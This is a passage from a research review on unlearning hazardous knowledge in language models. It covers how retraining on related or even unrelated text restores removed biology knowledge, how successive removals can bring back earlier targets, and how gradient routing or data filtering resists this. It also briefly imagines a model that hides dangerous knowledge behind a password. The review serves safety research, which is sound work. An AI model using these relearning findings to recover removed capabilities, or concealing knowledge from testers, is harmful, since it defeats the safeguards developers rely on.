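The gradient formula for collateral damage also applies to relearning. A small training step on a neighbor lowers the target's loss by about η × (**n** · **t**), where **n** and **t** are again the gradients of the neighbor and the target. Training on any neighbor that a removal damages can therefore help restore the target.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured this overlap in Llama-3.2-1B. The update that unlearned "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". For more distant facts, such as facts about chemical elements, the similarity was around 0.08. If the gradients had length one and the step size were 0.1, one training step on the Madrid fact would lower the loss on the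 Paris fact by 0.084, and one on chemistry would lower it by 0.008. Training on related text should therefore restore the unlearned fact about ten times as fast at first, but training on enough unrelated text could also restore it.

This is only a prediction for small steps, and the overlaps come from a model that hadn't yet unlearned anything. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argued that the gradients of a target and its neighbors stop overlapping once the model has forgotten the target.

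Sondej and Yang think that most unlearning methods damage representations shared by harmful and harmless knowledge. They think training on harmless text then repairs these representations, which restores the targeted knowledge. They ran 50 removals, each followed by the same retraining, and recorded the point in each removal when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Retraining usually reversed the unlearning that happened after that point, but not the unlearning before it. This pattern fits their explanation well, in which collateral damage and easy relearning have the same cause.

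### Weights that retrace their path

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied relearning in two-layer networks, which are small enough that researchers can read their knowledge directly from the weights. Each network learned to recognize several combinations of inputs. The researchers removed the network's knowledge of one combination, the target, and then trained the network on examples of either the target or the other combinations. They counted how many passes through the data, up to 60, the network needed to recognize 80% of target cases again.

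| Removal method | Passes with target examples | Passes with other examples | Runs that never recovered with other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 17 | none recovered | 100% |

The task-vector method calculates how extra training on the target would change the weights, then applies the opposite change. Distillation trains another network to imitate the original on everything except the target. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method left the weights very close to their original values, but the distilled network's weights did not resemble the original's.

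Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for recovery without target examples. A shallow removal might be fragile enough for any small disturbance to undo, or the later training might reverse the weight changes made during removal. To distinguish between these, they measured how much of the weight change during recovery was parallel to the change during removal. Suppose a removal changes two weights from (5, 2) to (1, 2), and later training changes them to (2, 2.1). The recovery change is (1, 0.1), and more than 99% of its length is parallel to the removal change.

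In the real networks, the average parallel share was between 0.91 and 1.00. For a combination of four inputs, random movement would give about 0.42. The measure doesn't distinguish moving back from moving further along the same line, but the target's return shows that the weights moved back. This is good evidence for directed reversal in very small networks. The researchers haven't yet tested it in large ones.

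### Genuine and apparent recovery

A higher multiple-choice score doesn't always mean that a model can use the knowledge again. When Hu and colleagues retrained an RMU version of Zephyr-7B on related text, its multiple-choice score rose from 30.9% to 48.1%, nearly the original 51.8%. But the average grade for its written answers rose only from 1.9 to 2.2, compared with 5.9 for the original model. Most of the written answers repeated a single token.

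A 2026 experiment on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct used school math problems, which are much further from biology. Before unlearning, the model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions. Two of the unlearning methods were ILU variants of RMU and NPO. Another, IDK-AP, trains a model to say that it doesn't know.

| Method | WMDP biology, before → after math | MMLU, before → after math |
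|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| RMU (ILU) | 34.0% → 57.8% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| NPO (ILU) | 27.2% → 44.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| Gradient Difference | 26.4% → 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |

Biology scores rose after the math training for all six methods. With Gradient Difference, the general exam score rose even more, so the training probably repaired a badly damaged model. For the other five methods, general improvement doesn't explain most of the gain. Math problems can't teach or imply facts about viruses, so any knowledge that returned must still have been stored in the model.

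How much knowledge actually returned is less certain. The experimenter also read the reasoning the models wrote for questions where they had switched to the right answer. The reasoning supported that answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for its ILU variant. In the other cases it contradicted the answer, made no sense or gave no support. These percentages are for a different method of undoing the removal, but a smaller check after the math training showed a similar pattern.

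As a baseline, the reasoning supported the answer in 63% and 60% of cases on questions that the same models had answered correctly all along. Much of the poor reasoning therefore came from lasting damage to the models rather than lucky guesses. If the 40% figure also applied after the math training, RMU's gain of 41 points would include about 17 points of soundly reasoned answers. That would be enough to show that some knowledge had survived, but far less than the score suggests.

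### Methods built to resist relearning

Sondej and Yang use their diagnosis to design a more selective method. In the layers that store most facts, each weight update is a product of the activations coming into the layer and the gradients coming back from the loss. Many components of both are common to thousands of unrelated sentences. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (CIR) finds these common directions and removes them before it calculates the update. For activations **a** and common directions **p**₁ to **p**ₖ, each of length one and at right angles to the others,

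**a**′ = **a** − Σ (**a** · **p**ᵢ) **p**ᵢ

Suppose the activations for the Paris fact are (5, 0, 1) and those for the Madrid fact are (5, 1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, so an update aimed at the Paris fact will also damage the Madrid fact. Removing the shared first number leaves (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), whose similarity is zero. In practice, CIR removes the average activation and 24 further directions from the activations, and the average gradient and 36 further directions from the gradients.

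Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B using Deeb and Roger's design, in which the model is retrained on some hazardous facts and tested on others. They stopped CIR once the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but let it rise by 3% for two competing methods because neither achieved much at the stricter limit. Even so, the drop in accuracy that remained after retraining was about 80 times as large with CIR as with the other methods in biology, and 30 times as large in cybersecurity.

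The ratios are this large partly because the competitors did so badly. If a competitor's lasting reduction were a third of a point, a reduction 80 times as large would be about 27 points. The test was also small. Sondej and Yang had 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions and tested on a fifth of the facts, or about 22 and 33 questions. They wrote the training sentences from the same questions, and they acknowledge that removing dangerous biology as a whole would require unlearning far more facts.

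Some of the remaining recovery may come from the retrained model learning to pick the longest answer, not from regained knowledge. The longest answer was correct on 52% of the cybersecurity questions where retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other questions.

A later study, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), confirms that CIR preserves general ability and resists relearning better than the underlying unlearning methods alone, but reports that retraining still recovers some knowledge. Adding a technique called MCU, which targets less prominent components of the model's representations, further lowered post-retraining accuracy on both parts of WMDP and on historical dates.

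*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes another way to reduce entanglement, called CLReg, which pushes the representations of the forget set and the retain set apart. After unlearning with a variant of NPO alone, 32 steps of retraining closed 53% of the gap to the original model. Adding CLReg made recovery substantially harder for two of the three unlearning methods tested, but it only slowed relearning. The targets were apparently facts added by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found easier to remove than ordinary knowledge.

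These defenses try to remove the target knowledge while preserving related knowledge. If they succeed, training on related knowledge will no longer restore the target through shared representations. But the preserved knowledge may still imply the target, as in the family tree.

Resistance to retraining also doesn't prove that knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger tested Representation Noising, a method designed to withstand further training, and recovered about as much accuracy as they got by training the original model. The defense had only made some kinds of retraining less effective. In the essay's discussion, Roger imagines a model that hides dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contains a password. If such a model also resisted retraining, testers could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

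A model can also fail to recover because it no longer works. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a six-billion-weight model, unlearn 100 sets of text in a row. With small training steps, accuracy on the removed text fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and retraining on that text brought it back to 80.0%. With steps six times as large, accuracy fell to zero and retraining raised it only to 2.1%. By then the model's accuracy on retained text was 1.8%, and it solved none of the math problems.

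### Related and unrelated text compared

Recovery from unrelated text is evidence against the idea that related knowledge has a special role. If training on math problems can restore removed knowledge of biology, then training on related biology isn't necessary. Related text would still matter somewhat if it restored the knowledge faster, because the removal would then be easier to undo. A fair test has to use equal amounts of related and unrelated text.

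Xu, Yue and colleagues compared relearning from the forget set itself, retained text from the same field, and unrelated text, with the amount of training text matched to the size of the forget set. The forget set restored performance fastest, though it may also have been reteaching the removed material. The other two restored performance more slowly. The researchers don't conclude that text from the same field works faster than unrelated text, which is the comparison that matters for related knowledge. They also worked mainly with scientific abstracts, computer code and math, not hazardous knowledge.

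Łucki and colleagues also used the same number of examples, from 5 to 1,000, for each of three sources: the forget set, general biology and Wikipedia. They draw conclusions about how little text is enough to undo a removal, but they don't rank biology against Wikipedia.

A rough comparison across experiments suggests that whether related text restores more than unrelated text depends on the removal method. Ten biology examples restored 92% of the score that Zephyr-7B had lost under RMU, and the math problems restored 92% of what Llama 3 had lost. Under NPO, the biology examples restored 66% and the math problems 48%. Almost any further training seems to undo most of RMU's suppression, while related text may work better than unrelated text against NPO. But the models differed, and the amounts of text probably did too, so the gap for NPO is weak evidence.

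Xu, Yue and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that recovery may depend more on similar sentence structure than on a similar subject, so a shared topic may be the wrong measure of relatedness. Biology articles resemble the forget set in both subject and sentence structure, while math problems resemble it in neither. Researchers could separate the effects of subject and style by rewriting the same biology facts in different styles. They could also train on equal amounts of text about RippleBench topics at increasing distances from the target. If recovery slowed steadily with distance while the style stayed the same, that would be good evidence that knowledge of neighboring topics helps recovery.

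## Whether removing a second capability brings back the first

Developers rarely make just one removal. People ask for their data to be deleted at different times, and a company that removes dangerous virology from a model this year may decide to remove hacking skills next year. Training to remove the second target can also affect the first, even though nobody is trying to change it any more.

Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, define two possible effects. *Forgetting reversal* is the return of an earlier target:

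reversal = accuracy on the first target after the second removal − accuracy on it just after its own removal

*Knowledge erosion* is the gradual loss of what the model should keep:

erosion = accuracy on retained data after one removal − accuracy on retained data after the next

Other researchers call reversal *knowledge re-emergence* or an *unlearning rebound*.

### How much comes back

Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then removed nine of those classes, three at a time. The table gives averages over three runs with different classes.

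| Method | First target, after its own removal | First target, after the second removal | Retained classes, after first → third removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 0% | 0% | 76.6% → 77.2% |
| Further training on retained images only | 0% | 0% | 76.7% → 72.0% |
| SCRUB (imitates the original model except on the target) | 1.3% | 2.0% | 77.2% → 78.0% |
| SSD (weakens weights that matter mainly for the target) | 6.1% | 6.2% | 68.5% → 37.9% |
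| SalUn (trains on random labels) | 1.3% | 16.1% | 72.0% → 71.6% |
| Boundary shrinking (trains on the nearest wrong label) | 12.9% | 45.3% | 63.2% → 51.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.3% | 68.8% | 64.3% → 64.7% |
| SAFER (Park and colleagues' own method) | 0% | 0% | 75.7% → 77.3% |

Either effect can occur without the other. SSD badly eroded retained knowledge but did not bring back the first target, while SalUn brought back the first target without such erosion. After gradient ascent, the model recognized the first target about as well as the classes it was meant to keep, though this figure varied between runs (standard deviation about 17 points). On a classifier of 100 people's faces, the second removal raised accuracy on the first target from 36% to 92% with gradient ascent and from 1% to 38% with SalUn.

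The retrained models never regained a removed class. If a removed capability returns after a second removal, that is therefore a sign that the first removal had only suppressed it, as in many of the relearning experiments. In the repeated rounds of email removal, by contrast, each retrained model revealed new addresses rather than the deleted ones.

Park and colleagues tuned each method's settings for the first removal and reused them for later ones. This is a fair test of a method that has to run unattended, but a developer who retuned the settings for each removal might see less reversal and erosion.

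Erased concepts can also return in image generators. In *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) erased six painting styles one after another from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the erasure method SalUn, a classifier recognized the first style in 16% of test pictures just after that style was erased, and in 36% after the sixth was erased. The recognition rate for the second style rose from 19% to 39%, but the rate for the third rose only from 10% to 13%.

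In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed five animals, one after another, from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their summary figures overstate how much the removed animals came back, because they include further falls in accuracy as well as rises. With further training on retained images, the average change on the smaller of two CLIP models was 5.2 points. Most of that came from the first animal, a tailed frog, on which accuracy fell from 56% to 40%. With gradient ascent, accuracy rose on only one earlier target, by two points, or one of 50 test images.

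The largest recovery of a removed class in that study is probably spurious. With a method called LIP, accuracy on the tailed frog rose from 0% to 74%, but accuracy on retained classes was by then 0.01%, so the model was probably labeling a large share of all images as tailed frogs.

### Masking by the second target

Park and colleagues suggest that a later removal moves the boundaries between classes, so that some forgotten images end up on the right side again. They measure this with a margin:

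margin = score for the original label − highest score for any other label

Suppose a developer has removed "bear", and the model now gives a picture of a bear a score of 3 for "bear", 4 for "wolf" and 2 for the next-highest label. The margin is 3 − 4 = −1, so the model answers "wolf". If the developer then removes "wolf" and its score drops to 1, the margin becomes 3 − 2 = 1. The model answers "bear" again, although the score for "bear" has not changed. The higher score for "wolf" had been masking "bear", much as one outlier can hide another in the onion effect.

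The second removal can also raise the first target's score directly. Gradient ascent on pictures of wolves makes every other label more likely, including the first target, "bear", and random relabeling may assign "bear" to some of the wolves. SAFER avoids this by training the model to divide its probability only among retained classes. It also keeps the retained classes in tight, well-separated clusters. Without the restriction on probability, the model after three removals scored 0.39 instead of 0.998 for similarity to a retrained model, where 1 means identical accuracy.

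The remedy works less well when there is no label to rule out. In another experiment, Park and colleagues removed individual people from a model that estimates age groups. Other people in the same age groups stayed in the data, so every label remained in use. SAFER's accuracy on removed people rose from 72% after the first removal to 79% after the third, while a retrained model's fell from 74% to 67%. Hazardous knowledge is more like this case than like an image class, because no single output corresponds to virology.

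### Conflicting updates

Lin and colleagues blame re-emergence on removals that push the same weights in opposite directions. Their method, CATA, works as follows:

1. It trains a copy of the original model on images of the target and records how each weight changes.
2. It reverses these changes and keeps only the largest 30%.
3. For each weight, it adds up the changes from all removals so far to find the prevailing direction, discards those that go the other way and averages the rest.
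4. It applies the result to the original model.

If the first removal changes a weight by −4 and the second changes it by +2, plain averaging gives −1, which cancels most of the first removal. CATA discards the +2 and keeps the −4. After five removals, accuracy on the tailed frog had risen from 0% to 16% with plain averaging, a quarter of its original 64%, but stayed at 0% with CATA.

However, plain averaging also dilutes the first removal when nothing conflicts with it. If the first removal changes a weight by −4 and the next four barely change it, the average of all five is about −0.8. CATA averages only the changes it has kept, so the weight still moves by −4. Dilution would also explain why, under plain averaging, accuracy on retained classes moved back toward its original level and the model still scored 34% on the fifth target just after that target's removal. The comparison is therefore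 stronger evidence that CATA works as a remedy than that conflict causes the first capability to return.

CATA suppressed earlier targets fairly well in a longer test, where none scored above 6% after ten removals. It did less well on CIFAR-100 with the larger CLIP model, where accuracy on "bed" rose from 0% to 26% after the second removal, stayed near 25% for the next two, and fell to 4% after the fifth. The study's summary figure compares only the first and last of these values, so it doesn't show the temporary return.

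### The effect of retained data

A retain term, or replaying some of the retained data, can pull an earlier target back. Let **f** be the gradient of the loss on the first target, **t** the gradient for the second target and **r** the gradient for the retain set. By the same formula as for any neighbor,

change in first target's loss ≈ η × (**f** · **t** − λ × **f** · **r**)

During the first removal, **t** equals **f**, so the forget term strongly raises the loss. During the second removal, the forget term no longer has this effect, but the retain term still lowers the loss. The values in the table are for gradients of length one, a step of 0.1, λ = 1 and a cosine of 0.5 between the first target and the retain set.

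| Training step | Cosine of first target with current target | Change in first target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| First removal | 1 | +0.05 |
| Second removal, barely related target | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| Second removal, closely related target | 0.7 | +0.02 |

The formula again holds only for small steps. A developer can also bring back the first capability more simply, by accidentally leaving its forget set in the data replayed during the second removal.

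The art-style experiment fits this explanation. SalUn replays retained pictures, while Cheng and colleagues' method uses none. With their method, the first style stayed absent from 98–100% of test pictures. But the two methods also differ in other ways. With Cheng and colleagues' method, the model's accuracy on styles and objects it was meant to keep fell from 91% to 67%, and this general damage may have helped keep the erased styles from returning.

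Two other results rule out retained data as the only cause. In Park and colleagues' classifier experiments, the first capability returned most after gradient ascent, which used only the forget set, and did not return after training only on retained images. Plain averaging in Lin and colleagues' experiment also used only images of the targets. None of these studies compared successive removals by a single method with and without its retain term, which would measure the term's contribution directly.

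Training on new data can also restore an unlearned capability. In *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025) had image classifiers learn and unlearn groups of ten classes in a random order. With most methods, accuracy on an unlearned group partly recovered while the model learned other groups, even though the researchers had deleted that group's images from the replayed data. They attribute the recovery to similarities between the old group and the new ones. Because the model was learning new groups at the time, this is closer to relearning than to an effect of a second removal.

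### Language models

The most direct test in language models is in *Forgetting-MarI*, by Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025). They trained GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, on a Harry Potter book, then removed the sentences about Hermione, Snape and Ron from the model's knowledge, in that order. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted the next token in those sentences.

| Method | Hermione, after steps 1 → 2 → 3 | Snape, after steps 2 → 3 |
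|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting (KL-GA) | 4.7% → 9.4% → 9.6% | 9.2% → 14.7% |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained text | 11.7% → 12.0% → 10.7% | 15.7% → 15.8% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 44.6% → 45.0% → 42.0% | 46.4% → 46.0% |
| Forgetting-MarI | 16.2% → 15.5% → 13.4% | 14.0% → 15.0% |

Xu, Ni and colleagues conclude that KL-GA tends to relearn what it had removed. The effect is small, since accuracy on Snape was 58% before his removal and only about a ninth of the loss came back. It may also be a partial repair of excess damage rather than memory of the sentences. The model scored 33.5% on another Harry Potter book that was not in this training, so KL-GA had pushed accuracy on Hermione's sentences far below the level for unfamiliar text, and a rise from 4.7% to 9.6% could reflect some recovery from that. All four methods try to protect retained text,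 but only KL-GA had a clear return, so a retain term alone doesn't cause one here.

The same methods produced no reversal in Llama-3.2-1B. Xu, Ni and colleagues removed three random portions of a memoir, *Careless People*, one after another, and accuracy on the first portion kept falling with every method. With KL-GA, it fell from 7.5% to 3.0% to 1.5%. Accuracy on the third portion also fell, from 34% to 12%, before that portion was removed.

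*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports the same early loss and explains that successive requests often have similar content, so a later target may already be partly forgotten. Unlearning it at full strength then removes too much and adds to the damage elsewhere. In an experiment with 100 requests, *FIT to Forget* (2026) found that gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B sharply reduced accuracy on both the targets and the retained data within 25 requests. *CURaTE* (2026) also states that unlearning harms retained knowledge more when requests arrive in sequence. In language models, this erosion of knowledge is therefore better documented than the return of a removed capability.

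Protecting retained knowledge can weaken the removals. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, which introduced CLReg, also tested four successive requests to remove news text. Retained knowledge eroded by 37.1% with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, and by 3.0% with CLReg added. But with CLReg, forgetting weakened from request to request. This could mean that later removals worked less well, rather than that earlier targets came back. Repairing the damage after each removal is also risky because the repairs by Ko and colleagues brought back harmful answers or left new holes.

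*Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found little reversal in models that answer questions about images. The researchers randomly split a forget set into five parts and removed them in turn. Earlier forgetting was "only *mildly affected*" with every method, while accuracy on retained questions gradually declined. The researchers averaged accuracy over all the parts removed so far, which could hide the return of a single part. There may also have been little forgotten knowledge to return, because when they removed the whole forget set at once from LLaVA-1.5-7B, gradient ascent lowered accuracy only from 45.8% to 43.2%, and the most effective method lowered it to 29.6%.

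### Related and unrelated targets

None of these experiments varies how closely the first and second targets are related, and the proposed mechanisms imply opposite results. If the second target masks the first, as "wolf" masked "bear", removing a related second target should bring back more of the first. If the two share gradients, removing a related second target should make the model forget the first more thoroughly.

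The memoir results favor shared gradients, since removing more of the same book deepened the earlier forgetting. One result from Lin and colleagues is evidence against this explanation. When they used gradient ascent to remove the tailed frog from the larger CLIP model, accuracy on the diamondback, a rattlesnake due to be removed next, rose from 46% to 82%. But the diamondback score was unstable. With further training on retained images, it swung between 14% and 56% over the five steps.

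Almost all the evidence on successive removals comes from image classes, painting styles, a novel, a memoir, news and questions about images, rather than hazardous skills. Researchers could use the hazardous topics in WMDP to test whether removing a related capability brings back more of the first one than removing an unrelated capability does. They could remove knowledge of dangerous viruses from three copies of a model, then remove knowledge of dangerous bacteria from the first copy and hacking from the second, and give the third only the retain-set training. If more knowledge of viruses returned in the first copy than in the other two, even when testers tried to get the best performance from each, the likely cause would be the relationship between the two removed topics.

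## Whether separating or omitting the knowledge during training avoids the problem

In most of the unlearning experiments, researchers tried to remove knowledge that the model had already mixed with its other knowledge. If the mixing causes the damage to related knowledge, a developer could avoid it by keeping the target knowledge separate during training or by leaving it out of the training data. But part of the damage may come from the missing knowledge itself, as with the classifier retrained without half of its couch photographs, and no method of removal could prevent that.

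### Reserving part of the model for the target

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, kept the target separate with a method called *Selective Gradient Masking* (SGTM). It is a version of *gradient routing*, which steers what a model learns from chosen texts into chosen weights. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the target. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the feed-forward network, the layer's other main part. The method works as follows:

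1. A classifier picks out the biology articles, which contain 3.7% of the text. The researchers label a random tenth of the other articles as safe to keep and leave the rest unlabeled.
2. When the model trains on a biology article, it uses all its weights to predict the text, but only the reserved weights change.
3. When it trains on an article labeled as safe, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the ordinary weights learn to manage without them.
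4. When it trains on an unlabeled article, all the weights work and change as usual.
5. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

Some biology also appears in unlabeled articles, such as one about a disease. The reserved weights already specialize in biology, so they tend to absorb most of what the model learns from these passages. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for removal. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

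For comparison, the researchers trained models on filtered Wikipedia data. A narrow filter left out only the biology articles, and a broad filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each loss as a compute penalty, where 38% means that an ordinary model could reach the same performance with 38% less computation.

| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge |
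|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The narrow filter gives the clearest evidence on mixing. The model trained with it never saw the biology articles and was worse at medicine and chemistry than an ordinary model, despite slightly more training on those subjects. Shilov and colleagues expected this because knowing biology helps with related fields. The 7% penalty is therefore a rough estimate of the damage from the missing knowledge alone.

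SGTM damaged knowledge of adjacent subjects considerably more than the narrow filter did, although it trained on the same medical and chemical articles. This is probably because the reserved weights also absorbed the biology in those articles, and some medicine with it. But SGTM also removed more biology. An ordinary model would need only about 1% of the usual computation to match SGTM's biology, compared with about 5% to match the narrowly filtered model's. The broad filter left out the adjacent subjects on purpose, so its 67% is not collateral damage in the same sense.

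Filtering improved general knowledge because the models spent the same number of training steps on fewer subjects. The narrow filter's gain was larger than expected from 4% more text. But the researchers converted losses to computation with curves fitted to only four models, so the excess may not be real.

Separation also made the removal harder to undo. A model that had undergone ordinary unlearning with RMU regained its original level in biology after 13 million tokens of further training on the subject. The narrowly filtered model needed 85 million tokens, and the SGTM and broadly filtered models needed 92 million. However, the SGTM model's biology loss initially fell faster than the narrowly filtered model's, which suggests that part of SGTM's removal was superficial.

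A developer might also want to keep a full version of the model for trusted users. The standard settings work poorly for this, because the model had an 85% penalty on biology even before the deletion. With looser separation, the penalty was 30% before the deletion and 88% after.

Later work has extended gradient routing to larger models and other designs. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used it on models with up to 32 billion weights, but to remove unwanted behavior rather than knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a version for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Hazardous text trains only a set of removable subnetworks, while general text trains the original subnetworks to work without the removable ones.

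### A controlled test of entanglement

Earlier studies by Qin, Baser and their colleagues found that facts with similar gradients or activations tend to change together, but could not show that the similarity was the cause. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested whether it was by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. The study used SGTM to vary how separate biology was from other knowledge, but did not delete the weights reserved for biology.

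They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on Wikipedia. Each model began with ordinary training and switched to SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. To check whether SGTM had separated biology from other subjects, they used three measures of the distance between the models' final-layer activations on articles from different subjects. On all three, biology moved further from the rest as the share of SGTM grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so biology was more entangled with other subjects in the three models at or below 40% than in the three at or above 60%.

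The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to each model: RMU, weighted gradient ascent (WGA) and Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR). WGA raises the loss on biology, concentrating on tokens the model predicts confidently, and includes a retain term. WDR trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. The researchers compared the damage to other knowledge once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes a typical token about a third less likely.

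| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects, most entangled vs. most separated models | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

The WGA result is the strongest because the six models fell into the same two groups as in the measurements of their activations. With RMU, the model with 20% SGTM was an exception and did about as well as the separated ones. RMU also did very little measurable damage to any model, which may be why the models showed no order on adjacent subjects. But damage can be serious even when average loss rises only slightly, as Ko and colleagues found when an RMU model gave incoherent answers about neighboring topics.

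None of the methods included the adjacent subjects (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment) in its retain set, so they had no direct protection. The fourfold difference under WGA is therefore good evidence that separation can protect adjacent subjects even when the developer hasn't thought to include them.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because SGTM may alter other properties of a model. The method concentrates knowledge of biology in a few weights, which might make it easier to unlearn. It may also change how well the model had learned biology before unlearning. Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained entirely with SGTM learned the subject poorly, and a rise of 0.4 from a worse starting point may not represent the same amount of forgetting. The experiment still rules out differences in data or unlearning method as explanations,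 which earlier studies could not.

### Leaving hazardous text out

Filtering avoids the need to separate the target, but it requires identifying which documents contain it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist of 6,178 terms. In a test that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the documents on dangerous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject. The list included terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", so the strict filter must have removed a lot of harmless medical text.

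The scores in the table come from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the model card for the unfiltered version. The multiple-choice column uses the 868 WMDP questions that are hard to guess from the answer choices. For the next column, the model rated each answer without being shown the others. Circuit breaking is applied after training and, like RMU, disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text.

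| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Circuit breaking, no filter | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% |

The milder filter halved the share of multiple-choice questions whose answers the model knew, from about 24% to 12% after correcting for guessing. When answers were rated separately, both filters brought the model's performance close to chance. General knowledge hardly changed with the milder filter and fell by less than two points with the strict one.

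Knowledge of harmless biology also seems to have survived. The researchers saw no notable loss on high-school and college biology questions. But they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP, so the result covers only biology less closely related to the target, not harmless virology.

Filtering held up well against further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of papers on the hazardous topics, and the models still scored below the original unfiltered model. Training on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. This comparison, which most relearning experiments lacked, shows that the circuit-breaking model had still stored the knowledge.

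Researchers tried to go beyond filtering by mixing deliberately false documents about biological threats into the last phase of training, but the filtered models' scores on a test of hazardous biology often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents helped the models guess better without teaching them correct facts.

AI companies also filter training data, but publish less about it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the model kept its useful capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of its open-weight model.

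The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering training data works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from relatively few documents, while a model can produce toxic text without special knowledge.

### How omission affects the nearest subject

Two studies look more closely at the effect on related knowledge by trying to remove medicine while keeping biology, the nearest subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens. The more effective version of token filtering replaces each medical word with a blank marker and doesn't train the model to predict the marker. A farming article that mentions an infection can therefore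 stay in the data without that passage.

For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering preserved more biology ability than document filtering did. It also removed much more medical ability overall. An ordinary model could match the largest token-filtered model's performance on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with one-thirtieth for document filtering. On multiple-choice tests, token filtering slightly lowered the biology score and had no effect on other subjects.

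The two kinds of filter also affected refusals differently. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Omitting knowledge can make it harder to train a model later to refuse one topic without also refusing unrelated requests.

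*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined document filtering with active suppression. Every 50 training steps, the method takes one gradient-ascent step on some of the medical documents that the filter removed. The table shows how much each method raised the loss on correct answers to biology and medical questions, compared with a model trained on unfiltered data. The last column shows how much medical text the largest model needed to return to the unfiltered model's level.

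| Method | Biology, 113 million weights | Medicine, 113 million weights | Biology, 1 billion weights | Medicine, 1 billion weights | Tokens to relearn, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.49 | +1.39 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.80 | +2.39 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.96 | +3.54 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
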